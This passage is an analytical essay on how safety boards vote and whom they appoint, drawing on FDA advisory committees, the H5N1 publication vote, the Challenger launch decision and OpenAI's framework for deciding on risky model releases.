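The first two members vote by their own signals. If both vote to release, the third member knows that both saw clean signals. Even if she has seen an alarm, the clean signals outnumber it, so she votes to release. The fourth member learns nothing from the vote of the third, who would have voted to release whatever she saw. He is therefore in the same position and also votes to release, as does the fifth. Economists call this a cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described the underlying behaviour in *A Simple Model of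 Herd Behavior* (1992).

| | Everyone votes at once | Members vote in turn and follow earlier votes |
|---|---|---|
| The board is right | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| The vote is unanimous | 17% | 58% |
| Chance of danger after a 5–0 vote to release | 0.36% | 4.4% |

A board of five loses little accuracy by voting in turn rather than at once. The greater harm is that a unanimous vote looks to an outsider like five pieces of evidence when it contains only two, and the real chance of danger is 12 times what the outsider would infer. Adding members does little to help a board that votes in turn, which is never right more than 84.5% of the time at any size, while a board of 11 that votes at once is right 92.2% of the time.

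Cascades are not inevitable. Banerjee's model concerns people who each choose for themselves, such as diners picking a restaurant, whereas a board member's vote is only part of a joint decision. Suppose the third member has seen an alarm after two votes for release. If she also votes to release, the system is released under a 3-of-5 rule. If she votes to hold, the last two members can still release the system if either has a clean signal, and will hold it if both have alarms, which is the right decision on the evidence. She therefore loses nothing by reporting her own signal, and the board can also use the last two members' signals. In 2000 Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved that, in a broad class of votes between two options, patterns of voting that are stable when everybody votes at once are also stable when members vote in turn. A cascade on a board therefore implies that members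 are not thinking about the joint decision or want to be on the winning side.

Some boards ask junior members to speak first. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, has a similar rule for death penalty cases, in which the least senior judges begin. This order can make a board right more often. With the cost ratio still at 4, suppose a three-member board has one senior member who is right 80% of the time and two juniors who are each right 70% of the time. If the senior votes first, both juniors should defer to her, because her signal is better than either of theirs, and the board is right 80% of the time. If the juniors vote first, the board gets all three signals and is right 82.6% of the time.

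This works because two juniors who agree have better evidence than the senior. But if the senior is right 90% of the time, the juniors should not outvote her. A majority vote with the juniors first is then right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than following the senior. It is probably still wise for juniors to speak first on such a board, because the senior can weigh what they report before the vote. The arithmetic also leaves out the main reason many people give for the rule, that juniors may not dare to contradict a superior who has already spoken.

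### The drug committees' change of 2007

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult new drugs and medical devices. Until August 2007, committee members announced and explained their votes one after another. The agency then switched to simultaneous voting, in which members press electronic buttons at the same time, the chair announces the count, and each member then states and explains their vote. The FDA presented the change as a way to make the process more transparent and reliable in its November 2007 announcement, *New Steps to Improve Advisory Committee Processes*.

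The FDA's guidance cited Banerjee's paper and later research on bandwagons. The FDA did not adopt secret ballots, because it wanted the public to know each expert's opinion. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the new vote as still open but no longer oral. Members could therefore no longer copy each other, but they were still responsible for their votes.

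*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 of these meetings from 1999 to 2016, with 1,091 votes. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% after. After adjusting for differences in products, questions and committee members, the estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

Earlier researchers took the fall in unanimity as evidence of herding. The new analysis suggests that much of it came from the discussion before the vote. Under the old rule, a member could skip questioning her colleagues because she would hear their reasons during the vote, but under the new rule she had to find out beforehand. The transcripts fit this explanation. Members addressed a larger share of questions to each other by name (9.9%, up from 8.0%), spoke for more equal lengths of time, and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers measured that range by how widely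 the words in each transcript spread across a computer-generated map of meanings. They attribute just over half of the fall in unanimity to this broader discussion, and the remaining effect of the voting rule was not statistically significant.

The committees' advice also seems to have improved.

| Drugs the committee recommended and the FDA approved | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
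| Later withdrawn for safety or lack of effect | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest, but given one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Approved with a boxed warning that the FDA later strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Greater caution does not explain the pattern, because the committees recommended 67.2% of drugs before the change and 72.1% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But there had been less time for problems to appear with the newer drugs. In calculations that allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. It is also impossible to count the good drugs that committees wrongly rejected, since rejected drugs rarely reach the market.

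The study also had no comparison group, because every committee changed at the same time, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years. Unanimity still fell and discussion was still broader when the researchers compared only the three years before the change with the three years after it, and when they compared meetings under the same chair. A gradual trend is therefore a less likely explanation for those two findings, but the evidence that drug decisions improved is weaker.

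False unanimity would have been harmful because the FDA followed the committees' unanimous recommendations 97.4% of the time, compared with 81.8% for their majority recommendations. If members reached unanimity by following each other, the agency would have been most confident in votes that contained less evidence than they appeared to.

Simultaneous voting does not remove the effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Seats determined the speaking order, and members who spoke later were significantly more likely to be in the losing minority, even in meetings that used simultaneous votes. If members copied earlier votes, late voters would mostly be in the majority. A more plausible explanation is that early speakers persuade others, while late speakers make their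 case after most members have made up their minds. The study left out unanimous votes, where copying would be most complete, so it cannot rule copying out. A board could at least change the speaking order between meetings, so that the same people do not always speak first.

### The H5N1 flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread more easily between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered whether the journals should publish the work in full. According to a National Academies timeline, the board first recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods, so that people who wanted to do harm could not repeat the experiments.

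The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and considered revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. A single vote on both papers would have hidden this difference. Twelve of eighteen is exactly two thirds, so the vote on Fouchier's paper would have met a requirement of at least two thirds but not one of more than two thirds.

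One of the six dissenters was Michael Osterholm, who directs the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP) at the University of Minnesota. He had voted for Kawaoka's paper. In April he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, who was responsible for science policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and copied it to the other members. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes his charge that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred" and gave a one-sided picture of the risks and benefits. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, written for *Nature*, also reports the letter and notes that the meeting was closed to the public.

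Patterson rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. She replied that nobody had designed the agenda to produce a specific outcome, and that Osterholm seemed to have misunderstood the purpose of the meeting. He had written that officials asked the board to reconsider its earlier recommendation, but she wrote that the board's task was to judge the revised papers and the other data presented at the meeting.

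The two questions could lead the same people to vote differently. A member who thinks she is reconsidering earlier advice will probably look for a reason to change it. If she thinks she is judging a new paper, she has no earlier decision to defend. The revisions and new data are also enough to explain the change, and neither letter shows how the board would have voted after hearing a more balanced list of speakers. The unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper, which Osterholm himself supported, suggests that the new material persuaded people on its merits, at least in that case.

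The board would have split 9–9 on Fouchier's paper if three of the twelve members in the majority had voted the other way. Speakers could plausibly have swayed three members, so the choice of speakers matters even if nobody intended a bias. NIH officials could have made the complaint easier to settle by asking a member from each side to choose half of the speakers and by recording members' views in writing before the first presentation.

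## Who sits on the board

Whoever appoints a board can change its decisions by choosing its members, without persuading anyone. The value of a member's vote depends on how many others vote, whether she knows anything they don't, how good her judgement is and what she stands to gain.

### Adding members

Under the jury theorem, larger boards make better decisions, but each addition helps less than the one before. If members are right 70% of the time and the cost ratio is 4, simple majority is the best rule, and a board of three is right 8.4 percentage points more often than one person. Going from three members to five adds 5.3 points, and going from nine to eleven adds 2.1. Members of a larger board also have less influence, and so less reason to study the test results carefully. The chance that one vote decides the outcome is 42% on a board of three, 26% on a board of five and 10% on a board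 of eleven.

Adding less accurate members can also make a board less accurate. Suppose a board of three, all right 70% of the time, adds two people who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 78.1% of the time, slightly less than the 78.4% for the original three. A majority vote of about 40 people who are each right 60% of the time is only as accurate as one person who is right 90% of the time.

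### Members who share a source

The figures for the example board assume that its five signals are independent. Suppose instead that all five members rely on the same signal half the time, perhaps because they have all read the same test report, and have independent signals the rest of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time, so no member's track record would reveal that they sometimes share a signal.

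With separate signals, a board that votes by signal under the 4-of-5 rule releases 3.1% of dangerous systems. With a shared signal, all five vote the same way, and the board releases the 30% of dangerous systems for which that signal is wrong. The average is

½ × 3.1% + ½ × 30% ≈ 16.5%.

| 4-of-5 rule, cost ratio 20 | Signals always separate | Signal shared half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous systems released | 3.1% | 16.5% |
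| Share of safe systems held | 47.2% | 38.6% |
| Total cost over 100 systems, in wrong holds | 50 | 97 |
| Chance of danger after a 4–1 vote for release | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Chance of danger after a 5–0 vote for release | 0.36% | 8.0% |

The board now does worse than if it held back every system, which would give a loss of 80. A stricter voting rule does not help, because the board still releases 15.1% of dangerous systems when it requires unanimity. A larger board does not help either. A board of eleven members that requires seven votes releases 16.1%, and no number of members can bring the figure below 15%.

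In the last two rows of the table, a 4–1 vote is now better evidence of safety than a 5–0 vote, because a split proves that the members had separate signals, while a unanimous vote may come from a single signal. At a cost ratio of 20, where the cutoff is 4.8%, this board should release after 4–1 and hold after 5–0. Kattwinkel and Winter's best rule also holds after a unanimous vote, but it does so to keep lenient members honest.

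Few boards would accept such a rule, and a chair can do better by asking members what they relied on. If they answer accurately, the board can apply the 4-of-5 rule when members relied on separate signals and hold when they all relied on the same one. This lowers the total cost to 65. Returning to 50 would require members who run their own tests.

Shared evidence also affects whether members will cast an unpopular vote. Suppose a system is dangerous, each of the five members votes according to the signal she sees, and voting against the system annoys management. If release needs four votes, two votes to hold will block it, so a member who has seen an alarm decides the outcome only if exactly one of her four colleagues also votes to hold. The chance of that is 7.6% with separate signals and 3.8% if the board shares a signal half the time. If the system is already in use and withdrawing it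 takes all five votes, her vote matters only if all four colleagues vote to withdraw. The chance of that is 24% with separate signals and 62% if the board shares a signal half the time. If she weighs the annoyance against her chance of changing the outcome, sharing a source makes her less willing to vote against the system in the first case and more willing in the second.

Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024), in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, proved more general results along these lines. In one example, a committee votes on raising interest rates. The public opposes any rise and can see how each member voted, so members have a reason not to support one. When a rise is warranted, members with more varied information have a stronger incentive to vote for it if a few votes are enough, and a weaker one if it needs many votes. Some committees fit neither case. The theory also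 assumes that members want the same thing and act without talking to each other. A member who can ask her colleagues how they will vote has less need to guess.

A board on which two members can block a release benefits from recruiting people with different backgrounds and methods, because they bring separate evidence and are more willing to object. When withdrawing a system requires many votes, this variety also has a drawback. The members know more between them, but each is less sure that the others will vote with them. Requiring fewer votes for withdrawal would reduce this problem.

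### Weighting votes by skill

If some members are better judges than others, equal votes waste part of what the board knows. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best alternative in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich start from their result. Each vote gets the weight

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability that the member is right. To allow for the prior odds and the stakes, the board adds up the weights of members with clean signals, subtracts the weights of members with alarms, and releases if the result is above ln(prior odds of danger × cost ratio). When all members are equally accurate, this is the threshold formula for a k-of-n rule.

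| How often the member is right | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Suppose a board has five members, an expert who is right 90% of the time and four others who are each right 60% of the time. The four have a combined weight of 1.62, less than the expert's 2.20, so at a cost ratio of 4 the board should follow the expert. It is then right 90% of the time, compared with 78.6% under a simple majority. Six members who are right 60% of the time would be needed to outweigh the expert.

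The other four members still matter when a wrong release is much worse than a wrong hold. At a cost ratio of 20, the board should release only if the total exceeds ln 5, or 1.61. A clean signal from the expert is enough if the others split two against two. If the expert's signal is clean but three of the other four have alarms, the total falls to 1.39 and the board should hold. If the expert has an alarm, the board should hold even when the other four all have clean signals.

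Boards seldom use such weights, probably because members rarely agree on who the best judge is. Jerry Mason, a senior manager at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, was asked about two engineers who knew the rockets' seals especially well. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that it was "kind of a horse race" who was most expert, since some people knew more about the gas flow and others about the metal parts. One fixed weight per person would miss these differences, so weights would have to change with each subject. Anyone who set them could also use them to favour allies.

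Weighting votes by members' accuracy can do as much harm as good if the board misjudges that accuracy. Suppose a board thinks one member is right 90% of the time and the other four 60% of the time, when in fact all five are right 70% of the time. It follows the supposed expert and is right 70% of the time, instead of the 83.7% it would get from a simple majority vote. This loss of 13.7 points is larger than the 11.4 points it would have gained if its estimates had been correct. If these are the only two possibilities, the board should use the weights only if it is at least 55% sure of its estimates.

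Track records are of limited help in weighting votes. If each member's past success rate went straight into the formula, a newcomer who had been right three times out of three would get infinite weight and decide every vote. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a gentler rule that sets each weight to the success rate minus one half. No weight can then exceed one half, so the rule cannot make full use of an outstanding expert. If records match true ability, an expert who is right 90% of the time would tie with four members who are each right 60% of the time.

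Updating a starting assumption about accuracy avoids both problems. If the board treats all levels as equally likely at the start, a member who has been right in *k* of *m* checked decisions gets the weight

ln((*k* + 1) / (*m* − *k* + 1)).

The newcomer who has been right three times out of three gets a voting weight of 1.39, as if she were right 80% of the time. That still seems generous, since a colleague who has been right 70 times out of 100 gets only 0.83. A board that thinks outstanding judges are rare should build that into its starting assumption, which pulls estimates based on short records towards the average. Berend and Kontorovich could not work out how often the updating method goes wrong.

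Estimating voting weights reliably requires a long record of each member's decisions. With five members who are each right 70% of the time, a board would need roughly 130 checked decisions per member to be 95% sure that every estimated weight is within 0.5 of the true one. Few safety boards make that many decisions, so equal votes are a sensible default, as long as the board screens out people whose judgement is little better than chance.

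### Appointments and the median

Skill and independence matter because members want to know the truth. When members differ in how much risk they accept, a new member can change the decision without knowing anything the others don't. For example, the five members want 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 percent of customers to get a new system. The board starts from zero, and each increase needs the required number of votes.

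| Change in membership | Result under 3-of-5 | Result under 4-of-5 | Result under 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Someone who wants 0 replaces the member who wants 90 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Someone who wants 100 replaces the member who wants 10 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Someone who wants 0 replaces the member who wants 10 | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Under simple majority, a single appointment can move the result only as far as the position of the next member on either side of the median, here 20% or 60%, however extreme the newcomer is. The effect also depends on who leaves. Replacing a cautious member with an even more cautious one changes nothing, because the median member stays the same.

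Under unanimity, one very cautious new member can block the release, while a bold one changes nothing unless they replace the most cautious member. A founder may therefore prefer a strict rule if they worry that later appointments will make the board reckless, or a simple majority if they worry that later appointments will leave it unable to act.

An unusual appointment can also damage discussion, because a member who sees the stakes very differently from her colleagues has a reason to misreport her evidence. An appointer who wants varied evidence should therefore look for people with different knowledge but similar views of the stakes, though people who know different things often see the stakes differently too.

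### Financial ties

A member's financial interest changes how much evidence his vote provides. Suppose a member of the example board has the usual 70% signal but, because he holds shares in the company, votes to release half the time even when he sees an alarm. He then votes to release 85% of safe systems and 65% of dangerous ones. His vote for release should get a weight of ln(0.85/0.65), or 0.27, less than a third of an ordinary member's 0.85. His vote to hold should still get the full 0.85, because he casts it only after an alarm. If the board excludes him altogether, it loses this evidence. It could instead ask him to present his findings but not count his vote.

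The FDA's drug committees give some idea of how large such effects are. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no financial ties with members who had ties to the sponsor, the company seeking approval. The results are odds ratios, so 1.49 means the odds of a vote in the sponsor's favour were 49% higher. The ranges are approximate and based on the p-values she reported.

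| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.1 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 |

The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) expresses the same results as probabilities. Members voted for the sponsor 52% of the time overall, 63% if they had ties only to the sponsor, and 84% if they sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor.

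Pham-Kanter concluded that the bias appears among members with ties only to the sponsor and not among those who also have ties to its competitors. The second half of that conclusion is weaker, because the range for members with both kinds of tie includes 1.49. The figures also don't establish that payments change members' opinions, since a company may invite people onto its advisory boards because they already think well of its products. If so, excluding them from a committee would still change the votes, but ending the payments might not.

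Other studies suggest that these ties rarely change a committee's decision. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association by Peter Lurie and colleagues at the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, examined 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, they found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and voting, and concluded that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that reached a similar conclusion.

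The two sets of findings are compatible, because one vote seldom decides a committee's advice. If ten members of an eleven-member committee each independently have a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, the remaining member's vote decides the outcome 24% of the time. Raising that member's own probability of voting for the sponsor from 52% to 63% increases the chance of a favourable majority by only 2.7 percentage points, and raising it to 84% increases the chance by 7.8 points. The effect on a real committee is probably smaller, since members tend to agree with each other. It would be larger if several members had ties to the same company, or if the board needed a unanimous vote to block the product.

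Vote counts also leave out what conflicted members say in discussion. This matters for lay members, who mainly speak for patients or the public. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 10.7%, the group took money from the sponsor. These ties often went undisclosed at the meetings. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes, but they note that at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, so a representative's vote could sometimes be decisive.

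### Gender and risk-taking

Appointers can seldom measure a candidate's tolerance of risk, so some look to easily visible traits, such as gender. In *Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?*, Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt (2025) tested whether a group's gender composition affects the risks it takes. They recruited 492 people in a university canteen in Kiel, Germany, and formed 164 groups of three strangers without revealing that gender was a factor. Each group had to agree on one of six lotteries. The first paid each member €4 for certain. The next four offered higher average payouts but more risk, up to an even chance of €8 or €2. The sixth was riskier than the fifth, but its average payout was no higher. Participants also chose among the same lotteries alone, some before the group decision and some after.

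When choosing alone, men picked a riskier lottery than women on average, 3.97 compared with 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 6. All-male groups averaged 4.19 and all-female groups 2.8. Some of that gap between groups would appear under any method of combining individual preferences. To check for any further shift, the researchers subtracted the average of the members' private choices from each group's choice.

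| Groups | Average shift from members' private choices |
|---|---|
| Two or three women | −0.07 |
| Two or three men | +0.29 |
| All groups | +0.10 |

Only the shift in groups with a male majority was statistically significant (p = 0.042). These groups also took more risk than their median member, but that gap was not statistically significant. The two kinds of group still differed in shift in regressions that controlled for members' own choices. The researchers tested other ways a group might combine preferences, such as following its boldest member, but none fully explained the difference.

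The effect is small. A shift of 0.29 steps corresponds to about 7 cents more in average payout per person, and 57% of all groups chose their median member's lottery. The groups were mostly young people playing for a few euros, and none had equal numbers of men and women. Lima de Miranda and colleagues warn that gender differences tend to be larger in tests that include a safe option, as theirs did. Men's and women's choices overlap a great deal, and people who reach a safety board may differ from students in a canteen. A board that wants a certain attitude to risk would learn more by asking each candidate what level of risk they would accept in a few concrete cases than by considering their gender.

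### Groups that bet on the ice

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that groups avoid extremes. Every year people in Alaska bet on the date when the ice on the Tanana River will break up, some alone and some in betting pools. *Moderation in Groups* (Adams and Ferreira, 2010) compared a large sample of these bets and found that the pools' guesses varied less than individuals' guesses, included fewer very early or very late dates, and matched the record of past break-ups more closely.

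Adams and Ferreira offer two explanations. Members who disagree may have to compromise, or people with extreme opinions may be less likely to join a group. Compromise alone could have a large effect. If the members of five-person groups guess independently and each group settles on its average, the spread of those averages is 45% of the spread of single guesses.

If a safety board's moderation comes from compromise, the board has heard the extreme view and weighed it. If it comes from who joins, the board may never hear from the person most worried about a hazard, because nobody appointed her or she refused to serve. A long record of past dates makes it easy to spot unreasonable guesses about the ice, but a board judging a new kind of system has no such record, and the extreme opinion may be correct.

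### The vote before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning in freezing weather. They feared the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. On the coldest launch until then, with the seals at about 53°F, more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reconstructed what happened that night.

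In a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, which gave Thiokol a veto. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

About ten engineers and four managers took part. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* that Mason had asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason polled only Lund and the other two managers, Joe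 Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, and all four agreed to recommend the launch. He told the commission that he left out the engineers because "we had already established that we were not going to be unanimous". The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The choice of voters probably decided the outcome. When the commission pressed him, Mason named two engineers in the caucus who he felt had supported the launch. With the four managers, they would have made six votes out of about fourteen. Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking in favour. A vote of everyone in the room would have failed unless several silent engineers had sided with the managers.

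Weighting the votes by skill would have made a launch even less likely. If, for illustration, Boisjoly and Thompson were each right 80% of the time on questions about the seals and each manager 60% of the time, then with votes weighted by log odds, the two engineers would outweigh the four managers by 2.8 to 1.6. Even that overstates the managers' side, because their votes were not independent. They shared an interest in pleasing NASA and had heard the same arguments.

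The default had also changed without a vote. At earlier reviews, contractors had to prove that their hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he could not prove that the motor would fail. Inconclusive data, normally a reason to hold, became a reason to launch. Yet a short delay would have done little harm. When General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, asked why the company could not wait a day, Mason said that it would have gained no more information. Kutyna replied that the temperature would have been higher. If losing the crew was at least 1,000 times as bad as a short delay, a launch made sense only if the chance of disaster was below 0.1%.

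Thiokol's managers had some technical grounds for their decision. A launch at 75°F had also let soot past the seals, so temperature did not fully explain the problem. During the caucus they learned of tests in which a seal still held after losing about three times as much material as on any earlier flight. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of engineering facts, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony about the burden of proof supports the finding that NASA pressured Thiokol, but it cannot show how much the fear of losing the contract mattered.

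The poll of four also hid the disagreement from others at NASA. When the conference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol then faxed a written recommendation signed only by Kilminster. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, saw the fax at about five in the morning and took it to mean that everyone had agreed. He later testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

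## How AI companies decide on risky releases

William Lucas knew of Thiokol's recommendation only from a fax with one signature. The directors of an AI company may be in much the same position when it releases a powerful model. The staff who test the model report to managers, who report to the chief executive, and the directors see only the information that reaches them.

Most large AI companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities in a new model would be dangerous and what the company will do about them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies did so after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account.

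In AI companies' safety frameworks, a "threshold" is a level of AI ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, not a number of votes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds and twelve with safeguards on deployment. None of the four companies discussed below specifies in its framework a number of votes needed for a release.

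### OpenAI's path to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The abilities are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. The decision then takes four steps:

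1. Staff test the model and write a report on its abilities. If it reaches the High level, they also report on the safeguards and the remaining risk.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.
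4. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI does not give the size, quorum or voting rule of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The members might never vote, because the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The company's leadership appoints the chair and members for one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

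OpenAI's published rules let the chair choose whether to hear everyone out or follow only her own judgement. Hearing everyone out can work as well as the best voting rule, because it uses the other members' evidence, which she would otherwise waste.

The ban on filibusters affects whether a model is held or released by default. On paper, a model at the High level is held until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But the chief executive makes the final decision on whether they do, and a divided or silent advisory group cannot stop him from releasing the model. If release required four of five votes, two worried members could block it.

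The group has some power over the questions that come before it. In doubtful cases, it decides whether the framework covers a model. It also approves the descriptions of each threat and can order deeper tests. It commits to keeping its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which suggests that it leans slightly towards release.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. This is a mild form of the unilateralist's curse, since the least cautious company can loosen the standard for the rest. The conditions limit the effect, though OpenAI itself judges whether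 it has met them.

OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. It does not promise to record how the members split, so the procedure does not guarantee that a director would learn of a split like the one at Thiokol.

### The committee above the chief executive

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

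The committee's powers grew again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now controls a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to its owners. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who opposed the reorganisation, lists these commitments. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders.

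In the terms of the example board, this last commitment changes the cost ratio. Suppose a wrong hold costs the public 1 unit and stockholders another 1 in lost sales, while a wrong release costs the public 10. A director who counts both kinds of loss from a wrong hold has a ratio of 5, and one who counts only the public's has a ratio of 10. The best threshold on the example board then rises from three votes to four. (The sum leaves out what stockholders would lose from a wrong release, which would narrow the gap.)

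Outsiders can't tell whether the directors vote this way. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its power, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The documents described here also don't state how many votes a halt requires.

### Two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to satisfy a new Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but differs from it in several ways.

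| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
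| At the most dangerous level | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it judges that a release warrants it and good testing is available | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or a delegate | Refers back to the Preparedness Framework |
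| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee and the board | Adds the directors of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes |

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of its older Preparedness Framework. The difference matters legally because OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks the newer framework. The critics are right that the newer framework has no rule for stopping development and gives the Safety Advisory Group a smaller role. But it also covers much smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and the older framework's promise on outside testing already left the choice to OpenAI. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

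The April 2025 framework still seems to be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and at the end of September the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its newer practices as still in preparation. The published text describes OpenAI as it was before the reorganisation, so it leaves out the committee's power to halt a release.

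### What is known of the system in use

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said the company had never pushed back.

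The committee has formally delayed releases twice, which shows that its power to do so is real. It is hard to say how strict the committee is without knowing how many models it reviewed or the reasons for the delays. The company has not pushed back, perhaps because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee asks only for delays that the company can easily accept.

A security incident that July brought OpenAI under heavy scrutiny. On 7 August the company concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had already paused some training, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026)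 describes.

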